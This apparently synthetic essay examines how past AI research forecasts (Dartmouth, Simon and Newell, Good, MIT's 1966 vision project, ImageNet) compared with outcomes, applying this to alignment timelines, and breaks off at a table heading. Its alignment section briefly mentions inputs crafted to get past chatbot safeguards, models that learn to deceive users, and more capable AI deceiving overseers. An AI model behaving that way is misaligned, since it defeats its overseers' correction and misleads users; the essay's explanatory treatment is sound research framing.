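# How long AI research problems take: past predictions, their outcomes, and what they imply for AI alignment

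## What it means to predict how long a research problem will take

A research-duration forecast is a dated statement of how long a named unsolved problem will take to solve, or how likely it is to be solved by a given year. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made such forecasts since the 1950s, about machine translation, computer vision, the game of Go and the shapes of proteins. In one of the best known, published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Enough time has passed to compare many of these forecasts with what happened. The comparison is useful because AI developers may not have long to solve the open problems of AI alignment.

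### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has a start date, an end point (the stated result that would count as a solution), a predicted time and a stated confidence. Suppose a roboticist had written in January 2000 that there was a 50% chance that a robot would tidy an unfamiliar kitchen without help by January 2010. The start date is January 2000, the end point is a robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen without help, the predicted time is ten years and the confidence is 50%.

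A forecast has little value unless its end point is well specified and people can check without ambiguity whether it has been reached, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) points out. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962), by the RAND Corporation analysts Marshall and Meckling, made a similar objection to the phrase "technically feasible". A proposed weapon seldom breaks a law of physics, so engineers can nearly always build it at some date and some cost, and calling it feasible cannot turn out wrong until someone attaches figures to the claim. The paper also noted that time, cost and performance trade off against one another. A team can meet almost any date if it may lower the standard, so a date without a fixed standard predicts very little.

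The error ratio is the actual time divided by the predicted time. If the kitchen robot had taken 25 years, the ratio would have been 25/10, or 2.5, and the forecast too short, whereas five years would have given a ratio of 0.5 and meant the forecast was too long. Ratios allow comparison between problems with little else in common. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky similarly suggested in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that projects in different technologies, which are hard to compare by cost, may be easier to compare by percentage overrun.

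A careful forecaster gives several dates, for instance a 20% chance of a solution by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The median forecast is the date at the 50% mark, here 2040. The median suits research better than the average because a problem expected to take ten years can take fifty years longer than that, but it cannot take fifty years less. If the forecaster thinks there is some chance that nobody will ever solve the problem, the average is not even finite. A good median forecast should be too early about half the time, so one late solution does not show that the forecast was bad.

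Judging a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should occur. People tend to be poorly calibrated when they estimate a range for an unknown quantity. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they thought were 98% likely to contain the true value, but the true value typically fell outside those ranges more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

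### The planning fallacy

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a project of his own that is the standard example of how such estimates go wrong. In the 1970s, a team set out to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. The team included teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a finished draft to the ministry. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two.

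Kahneman then asked Fox to think of other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch, at the same stage of the work. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and could recall none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Fox also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. Fox had known all this a few minutes earlier, when writing down an estimate much like everybody else's. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, which gives an error ratio of 4 against its central guess. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

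The question was clear, but the team's method for answering it failed. In the version that Kahneman published with Dan Lovallo, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, the end point is explicitly a complete draft ready for submission. The team estimated two years by taking the inside view, which means working from the details of the problem in hand, such as the number of chapters planned, the number written and the months needed for each. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which means estimating from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. That answer was seven to ten years, with a 40% chance of never finishing. The base rate is the share of the reference class that succeeded, here 60%, or the speed at which it did.

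The median forecast depends on whether the teams that gave up are counted. Suppose a hundred teams start textbooks and sixty finish, at an even pace between year seven and year ten. The fiftieth team finishes after nine and a half years, so that is the median forecast for a new team. Counting only the finished textbooks would give a median of eight and a half years. The gap can be far wider for research problems, because so many of them are still open.

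The planning fallacy is Kahneman and Tversky's name for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, which they saw even in people who had often missed their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. Part of their explanation is that a project finishes on time only if many things all go right. For a building, the materials must arrive, the workers must not strike and the weather must hold. If ten independent things each have a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. People dismiss each small risk and plan as though the total were small too. Flyvbjerg (2022), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately give a low figure to win approval. A scientist applying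 for a grant may have both reasons to promise early results.

How much weight should each view get? Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving towards the inside estimate only as far as such estimates have proved informative:

estimate = class average + r × (inside estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions of that kind and their outcomes. At r = 1 the estimate equals the inside view, and at r = 0 it equals the class average. For the curriculum team, a class average of 8.5 years among finishers, the team's own estimate of two years, and an illustrative r of 0.2 give 8.5 − 0.2 × 6.5, or 7.2 years. Under the same theory, the width of the range around the estimate is the width for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − r²). With an r of 0.4 the range shrinks by only 8%, so even a forecaster with some real insight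 should be nearly as unsure as someone who knows only the class record. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method to improve practice, but had no systematic test to support it.

The curriculum story is weak evidence for the method, because Fox was working from memory and Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome "surely a fluke". The better argument is that the record of earlier projects already includes the effects of delays that no plan would have listed. Divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials delayed the textbook, and similar problems had delayed the earlier teams.

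### Why unsolved problems are harder to predict

Predictions of working time are often quite accurate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's *Time Predictions* (2018) reviewed the research, most of it on hours of work rather than calendar dates, and found a typical error of 20–30%. Predictions were not generally optimistic across all the tasks, though software projects of at least 100 work hours overran by a median of about 20%. Errors were high mainly where people had little experience with the kind of task. Builders and programmers can draw on similar past projects, but nobody has experience solving a problem that is still unsolved.

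Marshall and Meckling compared the time ten weapons systems took to reach first operation with early predictions. On average, the systems took 1.5 times as long as predicted, with a range from 1.1 to 2.5, and predictions were better for modest advances than for ambitious ones. The sample is small, and military contractors had every incentive to promise early dates. But all ten systems were what Marshall and Meckling called operational development, which means turning ideas that had already passed experimental tests into useful equipment. This category would include a new jet aircraft but not the first jet engine. Marshall and Meckling left out basic research to keep the subject manageable, and said explicitly that it was no less uncertain.

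A contractor can list the stages of a building before work starts, but an open research problem may need an idea that no one has had. Anybody who could describe that idea well enough to schedule it would already have most of the solution. The problem may also have no solution in the form people are looking for. Forecasters also get little practice, since someone who predicts the date of a scientific breakthrough may make only a handful of such predictions in a career and wait decades to learn the results. Murphy and Winkler found that weather forecasters avoided the usual overconfidence when predicting the next day's temperature. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and feedback after each forecast.

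These errors can go in either direction. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which is called the planning fallacy, while outside observers tend to overestimate. A forecast for a research problem is usually a guess about how long some unknown group will take to solve it, so we don't know whether the typical error ratio for AI problems is above or below 1.

The reference class for an unsolved problem is other problems that were unsolved when someone first posed them, including those still open today. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that some problems have a reference class. They listed the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among problems that are "essentially unique", where the expert has only the inside view to go on. But although leukaemia had no earlier cures to learn from, plenty of other medical problems had once been open, and there was some record of how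 long each stayed so. Statisticians can analyse such records with survival curves and solution rates. Flyvbjerg also thinks that people claim uniqueness far too readily, and cites the managers of the Apollo programme, who insisted that the basic knowledge and technology for a moon landing already existed. That example helps less than it seems to, because an unsolved problem lacks such existing knowledge.

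### Alignment, and why its duration matters

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot check the work, which is the hard case. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

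Alignment research has a deadline, set by the arrival of systems that would be dangerous without a solution. Chess had no such deadline, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of nearly four embarrassed the forecasters but did little other harm. If an alignment problem needs ten years and dangerous systems arrive in four, the solution comes six years late, even if the forecast of ten years was accurate. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, estimates a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, and hopes that AI systems will themselves find the solution. *The Problem* (2024), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,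 gives a wider range. The institute's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

"Alignment" as a whole is too vague to serve as an end point. Three narrower problems will do better.

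- **Resisting adversarial inputs.** An adversarial input is one that somebody designs to make a model misbehave, such as an image with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it, or a request worded to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The problem is to build models that go on behaving as intended when a determined attacker knows the defences and can keep trying.
- **Inspecting a model.** A trained model consists of billions of numbers that no person wrote, and its developers cannot simply read them to find out whether it has, say, learned to deceive its users. The problem is to develop inspection methods that reliably find most of the problems in a model, including those that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal.
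- **Overseeing more capable AI.** Developers correct a model by judging its work, which succeeds only as far as the judges can tell good work from bad. The problem is to supervise AI that is more capable than its overseers, so that they still catch its mistakes and deceptions.

To estimate how long a research problem will take, we first check what earlier forecasters predicted and what happened. Next we define the end point and look for a measured trend towards it. We then score many forecasts together to learn how far to trust forecasters in general, and compute a base rate from both solved and open problems. We adjust that rate for labour, because there may be more researchers than in the past and AI may do part of the research. Neither shortens serial time, the part of the work in which each step has to wait for the one before. We apply the result to the alignment problem last.

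## Checking what was really predicted: AI from 1954 to 1992

We need the original wording of an old forecast to calculate its error ratio, because later accounts tend to give the date but omit the end point, the forecaster's confidence and any conditions. Several early forecasts about AI deserve their reputation for wild optimism, but some of the most quoted ones differ from the original text, and one may have been invented.

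### Machine translation and the Dartmouth proposal

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its developers had picked the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in five years, perhaps three, computer translation in important fields "may well be an accomplished fact".

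In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government, reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If general scientific text is the end point, the error ratio had reached 12/5, or 2.4, by 1966, and the problem was still open. But Dostert had not said how good the translations would be, and he had hedged his prediction with "may well".

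In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Michie (1973) called language the "graveyard" of many well-financed translation projects. He blamed the assumption that a computer could translate a text without understanding its subject, and borrowed an example from Terry Winograd. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence", or because "they advocated revolution". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second. A translator into French must choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, and grammar does not determine which is correct. A translation demonstration limited to 250 words and chosen sentences could avoid such cases.

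In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence", which gave the field its name. Ten men would spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. In the proposal's first paragraph, quoted in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), the organisers expected "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems". That is much less than solving AI in one summer, which popular accounts sometimes say was the plan. The organisers did not say what would count as significant, so hardly any outcome could have proved them wrong.

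Armstrong and colleagues still judge the proposal's predictions "very wrong", because all the tasks proved much harder than the organisers thought and remained unfinished in 2014. This judgement fits the general tone of the proposal, but not the sentence about the summer. McCarthy agreed that the workshop had been a disappointment, and said in 2006 that this was mainly because AI is "harder than we thought".

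### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon and Newell did give dates. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version of their joint talk, says that Simon delivered it at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts. Simon admitted that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". One could tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs of mathematical theorems, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Based on these programs and the speed of research, Simon made four predictions for the ten years to November 1967.

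Simon predicted in his talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in May 1997. That was 39.5 years after the talk, so the error ratio is nearly 4. Kasparov kept his title because the match was not for the championship, but Simon's exception for the rules arguably covers this.

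**A theorem.** The prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer had done so by 1967, and the date of success depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, which would give a ratio of 3.9. If that result is too minor, the first success might instead be one of the much bigger theorems that AI systems have proved in the 2020s, which would give a ratio between 6 and 7.

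**Music.** Simon predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, but he named no critics and no test. A "competent judge" had already told him that the Illinois computer's music was "aesthetically interesting", so a generous reader could call the prediction nearly true on the day of the talk. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* was stricter and counted only chess as fulfilled by 2019, on the grounds that computers might be writing music but nobody seemed to listen to it. We cannot calculate a ratio because the prediction's wording is too loose.

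**Psychology.** The published prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". This is clear, and it was wrong. Many psychologists did come to think of the mind as a kind of computer, but most of their theories were not programs or descriptions of programs, in 1967 or later. Conversable Economist prints the prediction without the words after "statements". That version could hardly fail, because any theory in words is a qualitative statement.

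The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. Bellman (1958), *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, sarcastically offered a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." The incentive is real, since optimists get attention at once and nobody can check their dates for years. Simon and Newell (1958), *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, took Bellman to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

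Simon never withdrew his predictions. In an email exchange forty years later (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would have made them again for the same reasons. He did not explain what made them successful. He may have cared more about the direction of research than the dates, but each prediction had included the words "within ten years".

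### Good, Minsky and the Fifth Generation project

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges and conditions, and changed the dates as time passed. Muehlhauser collected four of Good's forecasts.

| Year | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | machines that could tackle the hardest problems in science | 1978 | 16 |
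| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual activities | more probable than not by the end of the century | up to 35 |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 24 |

The 1959 range assumed that somebody would build the brain within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave the date as 1978 "for what it is worth" and warned that it might be wrong. If it was, Good wrote, we might have to make do with machines that were superb at retrieving information and could translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though without much inspiration. Good also estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and explained that this figure came from the number of neurons in the human cortex, but did not explain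 where the date came from.

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good postponed his expected date by 16 years. Even if we count the AI systems of 2026 as the "explosive development in science" he had in mind, his 1962 forecast has an error ratio of 4.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was "convinced" that "within a generation" few kinds of intellectual work would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast was plainly wrong, since no program of the 1990s could hold an ordinary conversation or find its way around an unfamiliar house.

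In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. It ended in 1992 without achieving its stated aim. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, counts it among several 1980s programmes that failed because their systems were brittle, meaning they often broke down in situations their designers had not foreseen. The project's error ratio would be hard to interpret, because ten years is a convenient length for a budget, and officials who ask for ten years of funding have not necessarily said that the project will probably succeed in that time.

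Muehlhauser thinks the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists in one narrow field. Some made money, and one that configured orders for new computers was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. A search for predictions of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992 found only three, all of which extrapolated the growth of computer power.

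### Misquotation and missing context

The boldest early forecast is one that Minsky denied making. In a 1970 article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach of *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined Shakey exploring the Moon alone for months, although according to one historian it could barely negotiate straight corridors.

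Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later claimed that he had believed in 1970 that AI might take from four to four hundred years, which does not fit well with his being "convinced" three years earlier that one generation would be enough. Minsky may have said something hopeful to Darrach, but the evidence for his exact words is too weak to support an error ratio.

Simon's best-known sentence is authentic. He wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the passage is about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as work in rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service work. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

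Simon's prediction was wrong even in context, because he said that machines would be "technologically" capable of any work, and by 1980 they were not. The context does show that he was not predicting that machines would replace everybody by 1980, as a reader might think from the sentence alone. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can keep a job that machines are able to do if the machines are even more useful elsewhere.

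Selective quotation can also mislead, even when the quotations are authentic. Mitchell lists Shannon with the optimists, quoting a 1961 statement that something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" would emerge within 10 or 15 years, but Muehlhauser lists him with the sceptics, citing a panel discussion from the same year and a 1963 article. In the article, Shannon wrote that first-rate translation would need some notion of meaning, a "rather formidable" step that might take some time, and that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Anyone assessing Shannon's record as a forecaster would need all three texts.

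### The cautious forecasts

At that panel discussion, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and later chaired ALPAC, argued with McCarthy and Minsky. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" Minsky set no date, so he could not have lost the bet.

In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers, which left fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

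By April 1972 McCarthy was saying that machines more intelligent than people might take five hundred years or only five, because some of the fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. In 1977 he told a reporter that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A memorandum in his files, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), takes a similar view in its advice on government funding. It says that nobody understood intelligence well enough to design a programme with a substantial chance of producing it in a specific time. According to the memorandum, such a programme could probably achieve vision good enough for industry, but could not achieve human-level vision.

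McCarthy may have learned this caution from experience. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. A range of five to 500 years is little use to a planner unless it comes with probabilities for the dates in between.

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how long it would take to build computers as intelligent as an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. By 1992 the 27% had been proved wrong, but they were the smallest group. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median answer at 50 years, compared with 30 to 40 in almost all later surveys. If the middle answer was a range and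 opinion was spread evenly across it, the median was about 42 years, which is still no more optimistic than the later figures.

Accounts of this poll disagree too. Michie, who reported it, printed a graph without the numbers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read the points as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%, which add up to only 62%. These are probably numbers of people, since 19 and 25 people out of 60 would be 32% and 42%. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says almost all the participants expected to wait more than twenty years, but more than a quarter had answered twenty or less.

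Muehlhauser concludes that the hype about human-level AI was real and concentrated between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have often exaggerated it. He describes his study as short and unsystematic, but the poll supports its conclusions. The famous forecasts were probably unrepresentative even in the 1960s, because the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. We therefore should not apply the error ratios of around 4 for Simon, Newell and Good, who were a few confident people, to AI researchers in general.

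### Why the early forecasts ran short

Early researchers often took success on a small case as a sign that they were part of the way to solving the whole problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

Many early programs worked by searching through possible moves or arrangements, whose number multiplies with each step. With ten choices at each step, five steps give 100,000 sequences and ten steps give ten billion. A program that does well on a five-step problem may therefore be useless on a ten-step one.

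Michie illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle of McCarthy's. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two adjacent squares? A program that tries one arrangement after another has far too many to get through, and a larger board has even more. A person can answer at once by noticing that opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Michie noted that nobody had yet worked out how to make a program find such ideas for itself. Forecasters could expect faster computers to search more arrangements, but they had little basis for predicting when someone would find the missing method.

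The early forecasters also assumed that tasks easy for people would be easy for computers. MIT made the same mistake in 1966, when its Summer Vision Project gave students a summer to build much of a visual system. Michie wrote that people mistake moving around and handling objects for simple skills because a lifetime of practice has made every human a "Grandmaster" at them. He thought a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a computer than guiding the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back. The Apollo guidance computer used routines programmers had written in advance for all probable situations, but on the way to the tobacconist the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Researchers now use the name Moravec's paradox for this pattern, in which skills that are easy for people are hard for computers.

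According to Armstrong and colleagues, the mistake was reasonable in 1955. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had a good reason to think parsing English would be much harder. One warning sign was that the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

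Mitchell includes both errors in a list of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The third is the wishful mnemonic, Drew McDermott's 1976 term for naming part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then assuming that it does what the name says. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something. The fourth is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and does not need a body.

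The two errors about scaling and difficulty explain the missed dates best, because they apply directly to translation, chess and robots. Misleading names may have contributed, but nobody has measured how much they changed forecasts. The point about bodies now looks weak, since AI systems without bodies hold conversations and write software. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that conversational companions had proved much harder to build than many people expected, and that the cycle of AI booms and disappointments would probably continue. Capable chatbots arrived the following year, and the boom has not yet ended. A forecaster who corrects for the optimism of the 1960s can easily become too pessimistic.

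### Whether anyone could have known

Dreyfus noticed many of these problems at the time. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, he described a repeated pattern in AI research of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He took an outside view, using the field's own short history as the reference class. Armstrong and colleagues call the report's predictions "astoundingly prescient". Choosing between Dreyfus and the Dartmouth organisers by their credentials would have meant trusting the wrong side. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI, whereas the organisers included people who had designed computers.

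AI researchers hardly responded to the report, which had compared their work to alchemy. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the report he decided that Dreyfus had been largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus did overstate his case, often calling something impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only the programming methods of the 1960s. Taken literally, many of those claims are wrong.

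Muehlhauser also guessed how an outsider studying AI in the 1960s would have judged the field. After less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, Muehlhauser might well have believed them, but after more than 40 hours would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. Muehlhauser already knew the outcome when making this guess, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that hindsight makes past mistakes look more obvious than they were. In their view, nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for saying that a computer could not do the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. They fault the organisers mainly for not saying that any particular task might turn out to be hard.

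## Deciding what counts as solved: computer vision

The error ratio of a computer vision forecast can depend more on the choice of end point than on the forecast itself. MIT's Summer Vision Project of 1966 has an error ratio of about 24 if its goal was to recognise toy blocks, and about 400 if its goal was to understand any scene as well as a person does. The actual plan was much narrower than the goal assumed in popular accounts, which is close to general vision.

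### The memo of July 1966

Seymour Papert, who ran MIT's AI group with Minsky, set out the plan in a short memo dated 7 July, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966). The project was an attempt to use the group's summer workers effectively to build "a significant part of a visual system". A camera would measure the light at points across a scene. Programs would use those measurements to divide the picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. Papert added that the dividing and describing were inseparable in practice, because a program can't pick out an object without a good deal of analysis of shapes and surfaces.

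The goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders, with a uniform colour or texture on each face and a plain background. In August the group would move on to similar shapes with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to objects like tools and cups.

Papert chose the task partly because it could be split up, and he divided it into ten parts among eleven people. One program would measure colour and texture, another would group neighbouring points with similar surfaces into regions, and others would trace each region's boundary and classify its curves. For example, the curved side of a cylinder has a boundary of four pieces: a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line parallel to the first, and a concave curve. A program that found this pattern could label the object as a possible cylinder.

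Papert's memo is more a work plan than a forecast. He gave no probability of success, and he fixed the structure of the work only until some point in July, after which the group would discuss what to do next. He did not promise that the system would handle photographs of streets or faces, or see as well as a person. But he scheduled cups and tools for August, which implies that he expected the work on balls and bricks to take about a month.

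### How the story grew

The version most people know is in the hover text of *Tasks* (2014), a strip from the webcomic xkcd. There, Minsky gives "a couple of undergrads" the summer to get a computer to identify the objects in a scene, and expects them to finish. A reader of the fan wiki explain xkcd suggested that the cartoonist found the story in a 2010 textbook by Richard Szeliski.

The computer scientist Matthew Turk heard a different account from Minsky in a class. In *50 years of computer vision*, Turk (2016) reports that the group was "not so naïve" and that the memo described one specific early project, not object recognition in general. An undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, did run the project, because the group wanted fresh eyes on the problem. Minsky had an obvious interest in telling it this way, and Turk was repeating it from memory. But the memo supports most of this account, since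 Papert named Sussman as coordinator and assigned the work to a team, not to one or two students. The popular story is right about the optimism, because recognizing cups and tools on cluttered backgrounds was far beyond what the group could do by the end of August.

### What the summer produced

The surviving documents describe several working programs, but no complete system. *Sides 21* (Greenblatt and Sordillo, August 1966) describes a program that took the brightness values of a picture and found the lines forming the sides of a solid or a flat figure. *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, October 1966) documents other programs in 25 pages. Leslie Lamport, later famous for his work on distributed computing, has since written that the document is "of no technical interest" except as evidence of an early habit of precise documentation.

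Adolfo Guzman, whom Papert had assigned to object identification, had a recogniser by January 1967. It could find three-dimensional and even curved objects, but only in a symbolic description of the scene prepared beforehand. In *A Primitive Recognizer of Figures in a Scene*, Guzman (1967) wrote that the input had to be noise-free and highly organised, and that the program recognised only objects with nothing in front of them. The program did not do most of the work Papert had planned, which was to get such a description from a camera.

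A year after the memo, the AI group used a scene of two white blocks on a black table as the worked example in its section of the annual report of Project MAC, the MIT research programme it belonged to. The group had chosen straight-edged objects because of the "many still-unsolved problems" with curved surfaces, so the balls and cylinders planned for July 1966 were still a problem. One program could find small rectangular objects, pick them up with a mechanical arm and sort them by size, locating one-inch cubes to within about an eighth of an inch. The group also reported that a method became much more complex and resource-intensive when they pushed it even slightly beyond the cases that suited it.

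The group's leaders, Minsky and Papert (1969), called most past attempts at computer analysis of scenes "rather fruitless" in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, which covers some work up to February 1970. They blamed the sequence of steps that nearly all of these attempts had followed: cleaning up the picture, finding edges, grouping the edges into objects and then identifying the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes to the next, and a program often could not tell whether a faint line was an edge or a shadow until it had identified the object. Papert's plan was vulnerable to the same problem. It divided the work into separate parts, which suited a team of summer workers, but the parts depended on one another.

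### One starting date, several end points

The same progress report describes a complete chain of programs that started from a picture and recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. If the problem counts as solved once programs can name simple objects in staged scenes, MIT had solved it by February 1970, at least for objects with flat faces. Papert scheduled 55 days, from 7 July to the end of August, and the work took about 3.6 years, so the error ratio is about 24.

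That is generous, because Papert's list for July included balls and cylinders. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) told their military funders that MIT's vision system could still deal only with flat-faced objects such as blocks, wedges and pyramids. If the goal requires handling curved objects, the ratio had passed 46 by June 1973 and was still rising, although another laboratory may have handled them before MIT did. The same proposal dates the group's first camera-guided block-stacking programs to 1965–66, though the blocks had to be well lit, with nothing in front of them. If that is enough, one could argue that the group met its goal almost as soon as Papert set it.

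A much harder end point is to match human accuracy on ordinary photographs. From 2010 researchers measured progress with an annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program makes five guesses for each photograph, chosen from 1,000 categories, and scores an error if none matches the label. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a program now called AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reported 4.94%, just below the competition organisers' estimate of 5.1% for a human. That was 48.6 years after the memo, for a ratio of about 320.

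The human figure came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. With a sample that size, the person's true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 4% to 6%, so 4.94% was effectively a tie. Microsoft's 3.57% in December 2015 was clearly better than the human figure. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% of 258 images wrong, and the winning program of 2013 had already done slightly better than that. The choice of human moves the date by only about two years, whereas changing the end point from blocks to photographs moves it by 45.

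The hardest end point is human-like understanding of any scene. The best models of 2026 can describe an unfamiliar photograph in sentences, read the writing in it and answer questions about what the people in it are doing. Some people will think this is enough, but others will ask for a system that never misreads a picture a person would get right, which no number of successes can prove. The ratio is about 400 either way, because a few years more or less barely change a total of sixty.

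| End point | When reached | Years after the memo | Error ratio (against 55 days) |
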